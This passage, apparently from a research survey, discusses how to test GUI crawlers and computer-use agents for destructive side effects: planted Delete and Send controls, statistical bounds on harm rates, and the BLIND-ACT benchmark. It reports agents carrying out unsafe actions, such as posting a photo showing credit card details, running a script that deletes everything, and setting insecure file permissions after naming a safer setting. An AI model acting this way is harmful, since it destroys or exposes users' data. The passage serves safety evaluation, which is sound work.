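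To find out which safeguard does the work, a tester could run four versions of the same crawler:

| | No gate | Execution gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Random order** | Baseline | Gate alone |
| **Impact ordering** | Ordering alone | Both |

Everything else should be the same, including the pop-up handlers, the method of finding controls, the starting data and the login detector. The difference between the baseline and "ordering alone" is then the effect of ordering. Comparing "both" with "gate alone" shows whether ordering still helps once there is a gate.

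The test applications need destructive controls in known places. *GUITAR-Bench* plants bugs in web applications, and its method could be a template. A language model edits the application's code to introduce a bug and writes a script that should trigger it. The researchers then run the script on a clean copy and an altered copy, and keep the bug only if its symptom appears in the altered one. People checked 103 of these bugs by hand, and 95 passed. A tester could check destructive controls more strictly by comparing the data in the two copies instead of the screenshots.

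A good set of planted controls would include several kinds:

- Delete and Send buttons with correct labels, with no labels, with wrong labels and in another language.
- Buttons that act at once and buttons that ask for confirmation.
- Buttons on the first screen and buttons at least three clicks away, which is the threshold for a "deep" bug in *GUITAR-Bench*.
- Controls with delayed effects, such as a setting that erases old notes the next time the application starts.
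- Harmless controls that look dangerous, such as "Recently deleted" and "Undelete", to measure wrongful blocking.

Testing for delayed effects is worth the extra work. In *GUITAR-Bench*, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, found 74.7% of the bugs that appeared on the screen where it triggered them, but only 50% of those that appeared elsewhere. A crawler may have the same difficulty connecting a missing note with a switch it flipped earlier.

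The applications should also contain login screens, along with decoys such as an ordinary window with a sign-in button in the corner. A person with a prepared test account would answer every request for help after the same delay. The tester can count the login screens the crawler missed and its unnecessary requests for help.

The tester should also record which planted controls appeared on the crawler's screen. Suppose one crawler sees four of ten planted controls and presses three, while another sees all ten and presses four. The first did less damage, but it pressed 75% of the dangerous controls it saw, while the second pressed 40%. In practice, crawlers can differ widely in how much they see. In *GUITAR-Bench*, where agents explore without a task for up to 300 actions, the share of bugs whose location appeared on screen ranged from 71.6% to 94.7%.

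One long crawl can provide results for several budgets. *GUITAR-Bench* ran some agents for 500 actions and scored shorter runs by cutting off the same record earlier. A crawler test could do this for both clicks and minutes, which would show how long impact ordering keeps harm down.

### How many runs are enough?

A few runs without an accident prove very little. If each run has a probability *p* of at least one harmful action, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

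*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without harm | 95% upper bound on the risk per run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with a crawler that does damage in more than half of its runs. GPT-5.4's 28 clean runs in *LegacyWorld* are compatible with a risk of about 10%, if we treat the tasks as independent samples of similar work. When there are more runs, dividing 3 by their number gives nearly the same answer.

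A crawler tends to repeat its mistakes, so a thousand clicks in one crawl provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials. The same applies to planted controls copied from a single template. *Task Success Is Not Enough* built its 201 tasks from 47 templates, so it calculated uncertainty from the templates rather than from the 2,211 runs. It estimated the gap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 at 16.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.9 to 24.8.

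Comparing two crawlers takes even more runs. If one does harm in 10% of runs and the other in 5%, a tester needs about 435 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planted controls make accidents more common, so the tester needs far fewer runs. If the rates rise to 60% and 30%, about 42 runs of each are enough. But those rates only show which crawler is safer in the test, not how often either would do damage in an ordinary application.

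Feng and colleagues use a similar calculation to set CORA's threshold. They take *n* actions that they already know to be harmful or harmless, and choose the highest threshold at which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Here *k* is the number of harmful actions the system would have let through, and *α* is the harm rate the user will accept. An *α* of 1% requires at least 99 labelled actions, even if *k* is 0. The guarantee also assumes that new actions resemble the labelled ones, which is doubtful for a crawler in an unfamiliar application.

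A limit that sounds strict for an agent can also be loose for a crawler. If the limit is a 1% harm rate, an agent that takes 15 actions at that rate takes 0.15 harmful actions on average. A crawler that proposes 2,400 actions in an hour could take 24 harmful actions and still be within the limit.

### BLIND-ACT

Researchers have tested agents for side effects much more thoroughly than crawlers. In *Just Do It!?* (2026), Shayegani, Hines and colleagues introduce BLIND-ACT, a benchmark for what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible. It has 90 tasks on a virtual Ubuntu desktop, 30 for each of three patterns:

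- **Lack of contextual reasoning.** The request is harmless but the content is not. An agent has to post the first photo in the camera roll, for example, and the photo shows credit card details.
- **Assumptions under ambiguity.** The user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder. There are two scripts, and one of them deletes everything.
- **Contradictory or infeasible goals.** The user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them.

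An agent can act safely without refusing. For example, it can open two scripts before running either, or fill in a tax form without inventing a disability.

A language model, o4-mini, judges each run. It receives the task, a note on what could go wrong, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the accessibility tree at each step. It then decides whether the agent showed a blind intention and whether the agent fully carried it out. On a sample of 48 runs, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93.75% of the time.

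Shayegani and colleagues tested nine models, first with a standard prompt and then with two cautionary ones. In the "reflective" prompt, they told the agent to consider safety and context, and to pause before every step to decide whether to continue.

| Agent | Intention | Completion | Intention, reflective prompt | Completion, reflective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 14.4% |
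| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 77.7% | 12.1% |
| **Average of nine models** | 80.8% | 41.3% | 61.4% | 27.3% |

A milder prompt, without the pause, reduced the averages to 65.2% and 30.0%. Prompting helps, especially with Claude Opus 4, but the agents still carried out more than a quarter of the undesired actions on average. These models are now well behind the best, so current agents may do better.

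In most failures, the model did not recognise the problem. GPT-4.1 showed a blind intention in 76 tasks. It never recognised the problem in 67 of them, and in the other nine it did but went ahead anyway. In one run with the milder prompt, o4-mini noted that the requested file permissions were insecure, named a safer setting, and then typed the insecure one.

In some runs, the agent chose to press Send as its last step, but the click failed. The judge counted the action as completed, while the human annotators did not. This weakness in the judge matters for measuring harm. A captured mailbox would have shown whether the message was sent.

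### What carries over to crawlers

The 80.8% figure doesn't carry over to crawlers. Shayegani and colleagues dropped candidate tasks that didn't reliably trigger the behaviour, which would make the rate high even for agents. Two of the three patterns also depend on a flawed request, and a crawler isn't given a request. Ambiguity also had a large effect in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where models made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests and 8.4% of other runs.

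The distinction between intention and completion does apply to crawlers. Llama-3.2-11B looks like the safest agent in the table if we count only completed actions, but it had more blind intentions than the other three models and was bad at completing them. Similarly, a crawler that tries to press Delete but misses because the accessibility tree gives the wrong position is safe only by accident, and better coordinates would make it more dangerous. Testers should therefore log what the crawler tried to press as well as what changed, and repeat the test whenever they upgrade the model.

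The prompting results are probably relevant to crawlers too. In its ordering prompt, GUIrilla instructs GPT-4 to "consider irreversible actions", which is a much weaker instruction than the reflective prompt. If many failures remain even with a pause before every step, one clause in a prompt is unlikely to be enough, though nobody seems to have tested this on a crawler.

Crawlers also need to understand context. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), every instruction is harmless and the danger becomes apparent only while the agent is working. In *SEAM* (2026), the danger arises from two facts that are harmless on their own, in areas such as allergies and medication, so an agent can recognise it only by combining them.

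A tester could set the same kind of trap for a crawler. The notes application's settings screen would show a retention period of zero days for deleted notes, while the trash-can icon on the main screen would look unchanged. A crawler that judges each screen separately would classify the deletion as recoverable, press the icon, and permanently erase the note.
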